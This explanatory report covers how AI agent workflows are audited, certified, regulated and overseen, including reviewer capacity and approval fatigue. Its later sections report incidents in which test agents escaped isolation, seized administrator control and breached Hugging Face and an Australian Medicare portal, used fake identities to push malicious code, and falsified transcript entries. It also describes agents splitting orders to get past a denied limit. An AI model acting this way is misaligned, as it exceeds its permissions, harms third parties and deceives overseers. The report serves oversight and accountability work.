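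Assessors can also introduce faults deliberately. They might delay a supplier's reply, corrupt a message or switch off an agent, then check whether the rest of the system stops the problem from spreading. In the server purchase, a delay combined with a change to the limit could have exposed the agent's reliance on an old figure.

Tests like these provide stronger evidence than paperwork. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, requires logging. According to myctrl.tools, a website that reproduces the requirements, typical evidence includes a screenshot of the logging settings or sample log entries. A screenshot can show that logging was on, but not that every tool call reached the log.

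The assessor must also be free to report bad news. *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells auditors to confirm that the people who run a company's AI systems don't control its assessments. It also calls for an independent assessment at least once a year, which should include services from other companies.

### Systems that nobody can test alone

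A company that owns all the agents in a workflow can test them together in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. This can expose failures that don't appear when it tests each agent separately. In a marketplace, a company can't run this test without its suppliers' agents, a problem that Reid and colleagues call the joint evaluation gap.

A buyer can give an auditor access to its own agent, but it has no right to let anyone inspect the supplier's, so hiring an auditor doesn't supply all the missing verification.

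Reid and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is a shared test environment, run by the marketplace or its members together. The rules would require every member to enter its agents, and members would share the results. Testers could plant a compromised agent to see whether hidden instructions spread from one company's agent to another's. They could also let the agents bargain for a long time, since deception and collusion may appear only when agents have conflicting goals and deal with each other repeatedly. Reid and colleagues cite a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, as one of several efforts to develop such environments. The environments would still need a way for different organisations to register and enter their agents.

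The other remedy is for a company to test its agent against simulated counterparties that it builds itself. The company can do this without anyone's permission and before it knows which suppliers it will deal with, but the results depend on its guesses about how those suppliers' agents behave.

Reid and colleagues mention copies of the company's own agent as possible counterparties. Copies are convenient but probably share the original's blind spots, so a company would learn more from a varied set of counterparties. For the server purchase, the company might build one supplier agent that stalls for a week, one that lies about its stock, and one that counts an order as "delivered" when it leaves the warehouse.

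### What a multi-agent test can find

GovSim is a test environment for groups of agents, although one research team controls every agent in it. Piatti and colleagues introduced it in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) to find out whether language models can share a limited resource without using it up. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents choose how much to catch, and afterwards they can discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. A run lasts up to 12 months. Two other versions replace the lake with a pasture or a polluted river.

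If the lake holds $S$ tonnes and the agents catch $C$ in total, the stock recovers fully only if

$$2(S - C) \ge S, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C \le \frac{S}{2}$$

The five agents can therefore catch 50 tonnes a month from a full lake, or 10 each. If each agent takes 11 instead, the stock falls from 100 to 90, then 70, then 30, and the lake is empty in the fourth month. An agent fishing the same lake alone could take 11 tonnes a month forever, so testing it by itself would reveal no problem.

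Reid and colleagues report that, under neutral instructions, the agents quickly exhausted the resource in most runs, although a sustainable strategy was available. Even the best model that Piatti and colleagues tested kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did worse when they couldn't talk to each other and better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone behaved the same way.

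Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the failure rates may not apply to current ones. The same researchers also set up all of GovSim's agents, so it can't show how rival companies' agents would treat each other. But it does show that testing agents together can reveal failures that testing them separately would miss.

### Certification backed by insurance

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification in one company, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and privacy. Certification requires an annual audit and quarterly technical tests. AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate, while an audit firm such as Schellman collects the evidence and writes the report.

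Early users of AIUC-1 include the software companies UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs, according to LRQA, an assessment company that works with AIUC-1. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company to obtain an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, and the policy covers what the company's agents do when customers deploy them. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that certified companies could display an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry of cloud providers.

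Supporters of this model argue that an insurer has a reason to test agents properly because it pays when they fail. Insurance also compensates people who suffer a loss, which logs and policy checks cannot do.

AIUC-1 covers a vendor's agent, so it is closer to a real workflow than an audit of a model. But the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows the audit includes, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The customer then adds its own systems, limits and staff. In the server purchase, the fault was in how the company had connected the agent to its access system, which a certificate for the vendor's product would probably not have covered.

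### What governments require

Illinois has gone further than other US states on audits of AI developers. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, effective 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act requires the largest developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York don't require independent audits.

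Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act and assesses its internal controls for compliance. The Act mainly addresses catastrophic risks from models, so a developer could pass its audit even if a customer had given the model the wrong spending limit.

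The European Union's AI Act applies more directly to deployed workflows. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Companies that deploy these systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to a summary of the Act by the software vendor Kipple Labs. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

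The Act classifies systems largely by their use. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that buys servers probably would not. The logging duty gives investigators records to examine, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to examine them.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed other approaches. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers' AI systems, and would have given developers some legal protection if they obtained certification. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules on their conduct, but it did not set a standard for workflows.

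The federal government has relied on a voluntary accord, which President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Because it is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court.

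| Instrument | Status | Whom it covers | Does it check a customer's whole workflow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | In use, voluntary | Vendors of agents | No, only the parts that the vendor puts in scope |
| EU AI Act logging duties | Law, with duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | No, it requires logs but no outside check of them |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, with audits from January 2028 | Large frontier developers | No |
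| California SB 813 | Introduced in 2025 | Developers that seek certification | No |
| California AB 1405 | Introduced in 2025 | AI auditors | No |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Six technology companies | No |

A company could therefore buy servers through a certified agent that uses a model from an audited developer, without anyone outside the company checking its own workflow. That check would happen only if the company commissioned it or a customer, insurer or marketplace required it.

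### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for repeat business has a reason to go easy on it. Under AIUC-1, vendors choose their own auditor. Zeltser warns that audit firms may compete by promising a quick and easy process, a practice that has already damaged confidence in SOC 2, an older type of report on a service company's controls. He is more worried about AIUC itself, because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, which earned their income from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

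AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents failed. That incentive is weaker if other insurers take on most of the risk, because AIUC could still earn fees from certificates while those insurers paid most of the claims.

Other safeguards don't depend on the auditor's finances. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Illinois requires auditors to be competent, screens them for conflicts of interest and makes developers publish the audit report. Customers can also commission the audit, so that the auditor answers to people who want to know about any faults. The Financial Stability Board's consultation discusses pooled audits, in which several institutions jointly examine a provider they all use.

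### Certificates that go out of date

An auditor tests a system on a particular date, but a vendor may change the model the following week. AIUC lists changes that should lead to another assessment, including a new model version, prompt, tool, permission, data source or approval threshold. It recommends retesting only the affected parts if the company can show the rest has not changed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* also call for new assessments after significant changes.

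This works only if the company knows about the change, so its contract with the model provider needs to require notice of updates. Quarterly tests help, but a faulty update could still go unnoticed for almost three months. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

A test can also go out of date even when the company changes nothing. Reid and colleagues imagine a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other agents. Six months later, dozens of agents compete for the same slots and have learned new tactics. The company can update its simulated counterparties and compare the agent's current and earlier behaviour, but it can't make its competitors announce their changes.

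### The cost to small firms

Outside checks can cost a small company more than the agent saves. Labelling 300 runs takes the same 75 hours whether the company places 50 orders a year or 50,000. A company with 50 orders a year would need six years to collect that many runs, so it would do better to have a person check every order.

Illinois avoids much of this problem by applying many of its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. But a small company's agent can do serious damage too, for example if it handles medical records. AIUC would instead match the depth of an assessment to the risk, so a small firm with a low-risk agent would need little outside review.

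Companies can also share the cost. A vendor's certificate can serve many customers, so each one needs to test only its own settings and connections. If a marketplace builds a shared test environment, small sellers don't have to build their own, though the marketplace might pass the cost on through its fees.

### What auditors would test against

Auditors of agent workflows have far fewer established rules to check against than financial auditors do. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one. Zeltser also points out that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's safety and society controls.

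The European standard for record-keeping, *prEN 18229-1* (2026) from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is still a draft for comment, and its text may change. A separate ISO/IEC draft on logging includes provisions for third-party access to logs, which an outside auditor would need.

Methods for testing several agents together are even less settled. Testers must first decide where the system begins and ends, even though agents may join or leave while it runs. Agents also adapt to one another, and testers must repeat each trial because runs differ. Each added agent greatly increases the number of possible situations. Reid and colleagues report that existing methods rely on simplified simulations, which leaves a wide gap between the tests and real use.

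Illinois partly avoids the shortage of agreed tests by having auditors check whether developers meet the Act's requirements, which include a safety framework that each developer writes for itself. This gives auditors a definite standard, but a developer with an undemanding framework may pass more easily.

Supporters of audits can reply that auditors can already answer many useful questions clearly. An auditor can find out whether the log matches the marketplace's orders, whether the policy check blocks a $15,000 purchase, and how many planted errors the checker misses. Companies could make these checks routine while researchers work on harder tests. There is still no agreed pass mark for a marketplace where dozens of companies' agents negotiate with one another.

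## The case for limiting agents to work that people can check

A company doesn't have to wait for better tests. It can give its agent a smaller job that staff can check with the tools they already have, and expand the job as checking improves. For the server purchase, the company could set four limits:

- **Fewer steps:** the agent collects three quotes and stops, with no negotiation.
- **Reversible actions:** it prepares a draft order, which the company can delete at no cost.
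- **Narrow permissions:** it can read catalogues and message suppliers, but its account can't place orders.
- **Human approval of what matters:** the manager reads the draft and places the order.

This design doesn't need a model judge or a hash chain. The manager who cut the limit to $10,000 would see a $15,000 order before the company committed to it. But the company would give up the negotiation, which might have got it a better price.

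### The argument against full autonomy

Many supporters of limits see them as a response to immature tools. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face go further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), arguing that some agents should never be built. They rank systems by how much control people hand over.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
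|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths to take | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | How to run a function, including its inputs | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it is running |

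The paper sorts claims about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits, including efficiency, grew with autonomy, but so did the risks to safety, security and privacy. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can impose limits such as blocking it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes and runs its own code can cause breaches its developers never foresaw, and might override human control.

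Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems.

They conclude that full autonomy has "no clear benefit", which seems to conflict with their own finding that some benefits keep growing with autonomy. They also list possible harms without measuring how often these happen. How much their argument rules out depends on the definition of full autonomy. An ordinary coding agent writes and runs new code, so it seems to belong in the bottom row of the table. But elsewhere they define full autonomy as running such code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent confined to a sandbox. Under that narrower definition, their argument would allow most business agents,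 including the procurement agent, as long as people keep some control.

### What deployers do

Most deployers already limit their agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. Of 306 valid responses, 86 described systems in production or pilot use. Sixty of these answered a question about steps, and 68% of their agents took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, including 47% that took fewer than five.

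Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation. Of these, 74% used human evaluation, 52% model judges and 42% rules. They could choose several methods, so the 74% includes teams that combine human review with other checks.

Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed limited their agents by fixing the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps engineers handle outages could write bug reports but not change the live system. Another, which prepared insurance approvals for clinicians, always checked coverage first, then medical necessity, then risks. The only team that let its agent explore freely kept it in a sandbox. Pan and colleagues think teams may deliberately keep humans involved even as agents improve.

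Their sample leans towards their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed rates. But Reid and colleagues found a similar pattern in their mid-2026 consultations. Typical customer-facing agents extracted information from submitted documents, or answered questions from a handbook and declined when they had no source. Most of the agent start-ups Reid and colleagues knew of sold tightly scoped agents, even though they expected start-ups to be the first to find uses for highly autonomous ones, because start-ups accept more risk.

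### How many actions people can review

Human approval requires enough people to do it. At a 2026 industry conference, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, an executive at the identity company iProov spoke of people with "over a hundred agents working for them". If 100 agents each take 20 consequential actions a day, someone has to review 2,000 actions. At two minutes each, that takes

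$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 2}{60} \approx 67 \text{ hours a day}$$

If one person can manage six hours of careful review a day, the company needs 12 reviewers.

Two minutes per review may be too short. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm judged whether an agent had answered web research questions correctly. Their reviews averaged between 6.5 and 9 minutes, depending on how the screen presented the agent's work. They were thinking aloud, which probably slowed them down, and a whole research task takes longer to judge than a single action. But at 6.5 minutes each, 2,000 reviews would take about 217 hours.

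A company can also use the calculation to decide how much work to give its agents. With $R$ reviewers who each work $h$ hours a day and need $t$ minutes per action, the most they can review is

$$N = \frac{60\,R\,h}{t}$$

One reviewer working six hours at two minutes per action can review 180 actions. If the agents produce more than that, the company has to hire more reviewers, cut the agents' work or let some actions through without approval.

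### How well people catch errors

Reviewers miss many problems even when they have enough time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

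Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers may have taken less care in a test environment than they would with their own code, or more care because they knew someone was evaluating them.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested subtler errors. Thirty-six people used a coding agent to complete Python tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the checks supplied with the task. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. On 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

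| Study | Reviewers | Error | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Dangerous command in a permission prompt | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with basic Python or better | Faulty code that passed the supplied checks | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 technology workers | Wrong answer to a research question | 39%, 52% or 65%, depending on the display |

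In the research tasks, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The display helped another group of 12 find errors faster, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

Suppose 1% of the 2,000 daily actions, or 20, are dangerous. Reviewers who caught errors at the rate in Anthropic's experiment would work for 67 hours, stop about three of the dangerous actions and approve the other 17.

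### Why people approve without reading

Engineers call this approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review.

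The share was still 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among those who didn't. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard about and how many prompts they approved. The developers reported their own behaviour, and the sample isn't representative.

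Sometimes an approval prompt doesn't give even a careful reader enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a routine-looking command that ran a script whose contents the user couldn't see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. A reviewer who sees "Place order: $15,000" can't tell from the prompt that someone cut the limit yesterday.

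### Asking less often

Requiring more approvals can make a workflow less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two ways of supervising the same coding agent. In one, a person receives five requests and reads each carefully. In the other, the person has already approved hundreds of harmless actions when a malicious one appears, and approves it too.

It would be better to save people's attention for decisions they can judge. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than error, but they suggest that people read the plans. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who inspect the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve several risky types of action. For the server purchase, the manager might approve the list of requirements and the final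 order, with the current limit displayed beside the price, and skip the messages in between.

A refusal has to cover the goal as well as the command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents look for another route after a user denies permission. If the manager rejects a $15,000 order, the agent might try two orders of $7,500 unless someone has limited the total.

Automated checks can take over some of the routine approvals. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands in its experiment. The human testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

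### What limits cost and whether they last

Critics object that limits make agents much less useful. An agent that stops every few steps can't work overnight, and an agent that only drafts orders leaves the negotiating to staff. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automated check instead of prompts submit about 25% more code changes for review. That comparison may overstate the benefit, since people who switch may already have been more productive, and more changes don't necessarily mean better software.

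Limits also tend to loosen over time. A quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's coding agent start with permission prompts switched off. In August 2026, the company made the automated check the default on several plans, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A company that keeps stricter limits than its competitors may look slow, and its staff may work around the limits.

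Supporters reply that limits don't have to be permanent. A company can start by approving every order, count the errors and then let the agent place small orders alone. If reviewers check $n$ orders and find nothing wrong, the company can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below

$$e_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n\,c}$$

where $c$ is the share of errors that the reviewers catch. After 300 clean orders, perfect reviewers would support a limit of 1%. If they catch only 40% of errors, the same record supports only 2.5%, so the company has to test its reviewers before it relies on their verdicts. A clean record on $500 orders also reveals little about $15,000 ones, which is a reason to raise the limit in small steps.

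Some teams already combine automated and human review. Among the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, those using model judges sent experts the low-confidence results and a random sample of the rest. The amount of review an agent needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

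Developers seem open to giving agents more autonomy in exchange for such limits. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to do so, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. At present, though, an agent's autonomy varies more with its user than with its task. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Measuring reliability first also takes time, and a competitor that skips it can offer a faster service long before customers notice any difference in errors.

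## Whether evidence gathered after the event is enough

A company that lets its agent place small orders on its own will learn about some mistakes only from the records. People who would build records first accept this because they expect a good record to show what went wrong and who was responsible, so that the company can repair the damage and change the agent or its rules. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues along these lines and suggests picking one consequential action an agent took last week and trying to explain, using only existing records, which agent took it, why it was allowed and what influenced it.

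People who would put enforcement first reply that a record can't undo the leak of a file. They would rather block bad actions in advance, even if that means blocking some good ones too.

Which side is right about a given workflow depends on how much harm an agent does before anyone notices, and how much of that harm the company can undo. The dates of several incidents in 2026 help estimate how much harm happens before anyone notices. All happened during AI evaluations, most with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They are useful evidence about detection and reporting, but they can't show how often ordinary business agents misbehave.

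### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit security flaws. Agents that it meant to keep isolated reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for ways to pass their tests, and nobody had told them to break in.

A technical report by OpenAI shows that its staff had evidence weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents using such a board in a security test. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

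On 5 July, after agents had overloaded a shared system, a second investigation found that they had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the system, closed the route they had used and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the breach, and the responders identified its source correctly. A more detailed log might not have changed their decision. They needed a rule to stop the test after such a finding.

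Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to files containing Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation and found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. The companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing their records. This supports the case for keeping records on both sides.

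### What the investigators had to work with

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

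The investigators had around 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. Few companies will ever have such a detailed record of their own agents, but it still had gaps. Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, and METR estimates that it saw a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the team had to reconstruct those. It checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

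About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, in which an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. Every case the team found was a small experiment and easy to spot. The team saw no sign that agents had managed to delete or rewrite messages, but it couldn't rule this out. Agents had administrator control of the system that stored the messages by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't copy the messages until 20 July. A tamper-evident log with its latest hash stored elsewhere could have shown whether anyone had altered the earlier messages.

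Even genuine entries were hard to interpret. The investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects until their third visit, when they learned it was an agent's name.

Nobody could have read all these transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewing agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, and in one case failed to make clear that the other agent's behaviour was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was deliberately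 misleading.

### Twelve weeks before Australia was told

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September, 84 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts the access in the early hours of 19 June in Australian time, which makes the gap 83 days when both dates are in Australian time.

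OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after searching back through what it described as billions of test and training runs. It attributed the remaining delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

More delays followed in Australia. OpenAI had emailed an address for security tips from the public, and Information Age reports that staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office didn't hear about it until nine days after OpenAI sent it.

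This case supports both sides. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's stored runs, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A second record held by the victim is useful only if somebody reads it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems missed the breach and that the official investigation will ask why.

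But OpenAI's records also went unread for about eight weeks. The company is spending more than $500,000 a day to review around 50 petabytes of data, and it has informed over 100 organisations of incidents. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, so the direct harm may have been small. But the weakness the agent used probably stayed open during those weeks, and someone malicious could have found it.

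Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned to inform people "even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Early notice will sometimes be wrong, but it lets the other organisation check its logs before deleting them.

### One hour, counted from the alert

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, responded faster. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security test in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to win approval.

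On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Within an hour of noticing it, the team had ended every run and isolated the machines, but the agents' actions had begun on 25 July. Infosecurity Magazine presents the response as an example of what good visibility achieves. AISI acknowledges that it relied on general network monitoring and that a monitor built to watch the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

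The malicious code never entered the project because a human maintainer had to approve the change and refused. The people at risk controlled that check, and it came before the action took effect. AISI's records helped afterward, when a review of all 122 runs found nine besides the one the alert had pointed to.

| Incident | First act | Operator detects it | Affected party told | Act to detection | Detection to notice |
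|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 8 days | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days |
| AISI test | 25 July | 28 July | By 4 August | Up to 3 days | Up to 7 days |

The last notice date is the day AISI published its account, which was 4 August according to Cyber Daily. AISI had told the software platform GitHub beforehand.

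Anthropic's case has a longer gap but fewer known dates. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest events were three to four months old by then. This gap isn't comparable with those in the table, because public disclosure and notice to a victim can happen on different days.

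Even the shortest delay in the table, up to three days, is long for a business agent that can place an order in seconds.

### Finding the agent and the step

After detecting a failure, an investigator has to find its cause. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models could do this. They built a dataset called Who&When from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

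They define responsibility with a thought experiment. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace the action of agent $i$ at step $t$ with a correct one, let the run continue, and call the result $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The original action was a decisive error if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several actions qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause.

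The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best for naming the step was right only 14.2%. Models were better at finding the agent when given the whole log at once, and better at finding the step when they went through the log step by step.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a related task: finding and classifying 841 errors that people had marked in 148 traces. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

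Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so these scores probably understate what current ones can do. METR's investigation is more recent, though it didn't produce a score. Its agents made a huge record searchable, and the team thinks the work would have been impossible in the time available without them. The team also thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

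Tracing an action to an agent was much easier than explaining why the agent took it. METR looked for the actions that had produced 100 random messages and concluded that agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A company with good records can therefore expect to identify the agent that placed an order more readily than it can explain the agent's decision.

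### When no single step is to blame

Some failed runs have no decisive error under the Who&When definition, because no single corrected action would have rescued them. In the fishing game described earlier, five agents who each take 11 tonnes a month empty the lake in the fourth month. If one of them catches nothing in the first month, the other four take 44 tonnes, the stock recovers to 100, and the lake is empty in the fifth month instead. Correcting any other single catch doesn't save the lake either. Even a complete and accurate log of this run therefore contains no decisive error.

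The server purchase has the opposite problem. The deal would have stayed within the right limit if the manager had entered $10,000 at the start, or if the agent had read the limit again before closing. Choosing the earliest mistake as the cause is a convention and doesn't settle who should pay.

The Hugging Face incident was even harder to attribute to one agent. One agent started the main message board, but others had set up a different board about five hours earlier. A later agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, but it wasn't a main coordinator of the attack. Stopping either of these two agents might have changed little.

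OpenAI blames a combination of impossible test tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. The designers of the test estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents also believed that a grader would read their transcripts to look for cheating, and this belief motivated much of their activity. An investigator could see this belief in the transcripts but had to ask OpenAI to learn that no such grader existed.

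Part of the explanation lay outside the incident's records. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents had increased sharply as training went on. METR's investigation didn't cover training. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, a full investigation of causes would have to cover it and might take weeks or months. A company that only uses an agent has no access to its training records, so it may never be able to finish such an investigation.

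### Holding payment and undoing actions

Supporters of records have several ways to make late evidence more useful, including delayed settlement, which means waiting before money or goods change hands. For example, Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period for the server purchase. The wait helps only if someone notices the mistake before it ends.

Let $e$ be the share of bad orders, $H$ the loss from each one, $D$ the number of days until someone notices, and $c$ the cost of delaying an order by one day. With a wait of $w$ days, the expected cost per order is

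$$C(w) = e\,H\,P(D > w) + c\,w$$

Suppose 1% of orders are bad, each bad order costs $15,000, and a day's delay costs $5. The shares in the second column are invented for illustration.

| Wait | Bad orders noticed in time | Loss per order | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $150 | $0 | $150 |
| 1 day | 50% | $75 | $5 | $80 |
| 7 days | 90% | $15 | $35 | $50 |
| 30 days | 99% | $1.50 | $150 | $151.50 |

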